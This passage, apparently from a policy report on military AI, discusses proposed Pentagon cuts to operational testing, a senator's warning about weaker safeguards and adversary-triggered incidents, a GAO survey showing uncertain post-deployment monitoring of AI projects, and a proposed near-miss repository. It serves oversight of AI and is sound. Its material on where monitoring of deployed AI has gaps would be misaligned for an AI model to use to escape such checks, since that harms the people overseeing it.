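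Good rules also need enough people and time to carry them out. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its operational test office by two-thirds. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also raised the possibility that an adversary could trigger such incidents involving hastily fielded US systems to get allies to restrict American access to their bases.

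A Government Accountability Office survey, reported by NPR, gives some evidence of gaps in practice. Officials on six of ten AI projects had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether monitoring would continue after deployment. Identifying risks may simply mean that a team has looked for them. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying, although some projects were at an early stage. The survey compared the projects with a separate set of guidelines, so it does not show that they violated Directive 3000.09.

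A repository of near misses could supply evidence that a short test cannot. If people catch 19 of every 20 dangerous recommendations, near misses will be 19 times as common as harmful mistakes, so engineers will have many more cases to learn from. The repository would still omit errors that nobody noticed.
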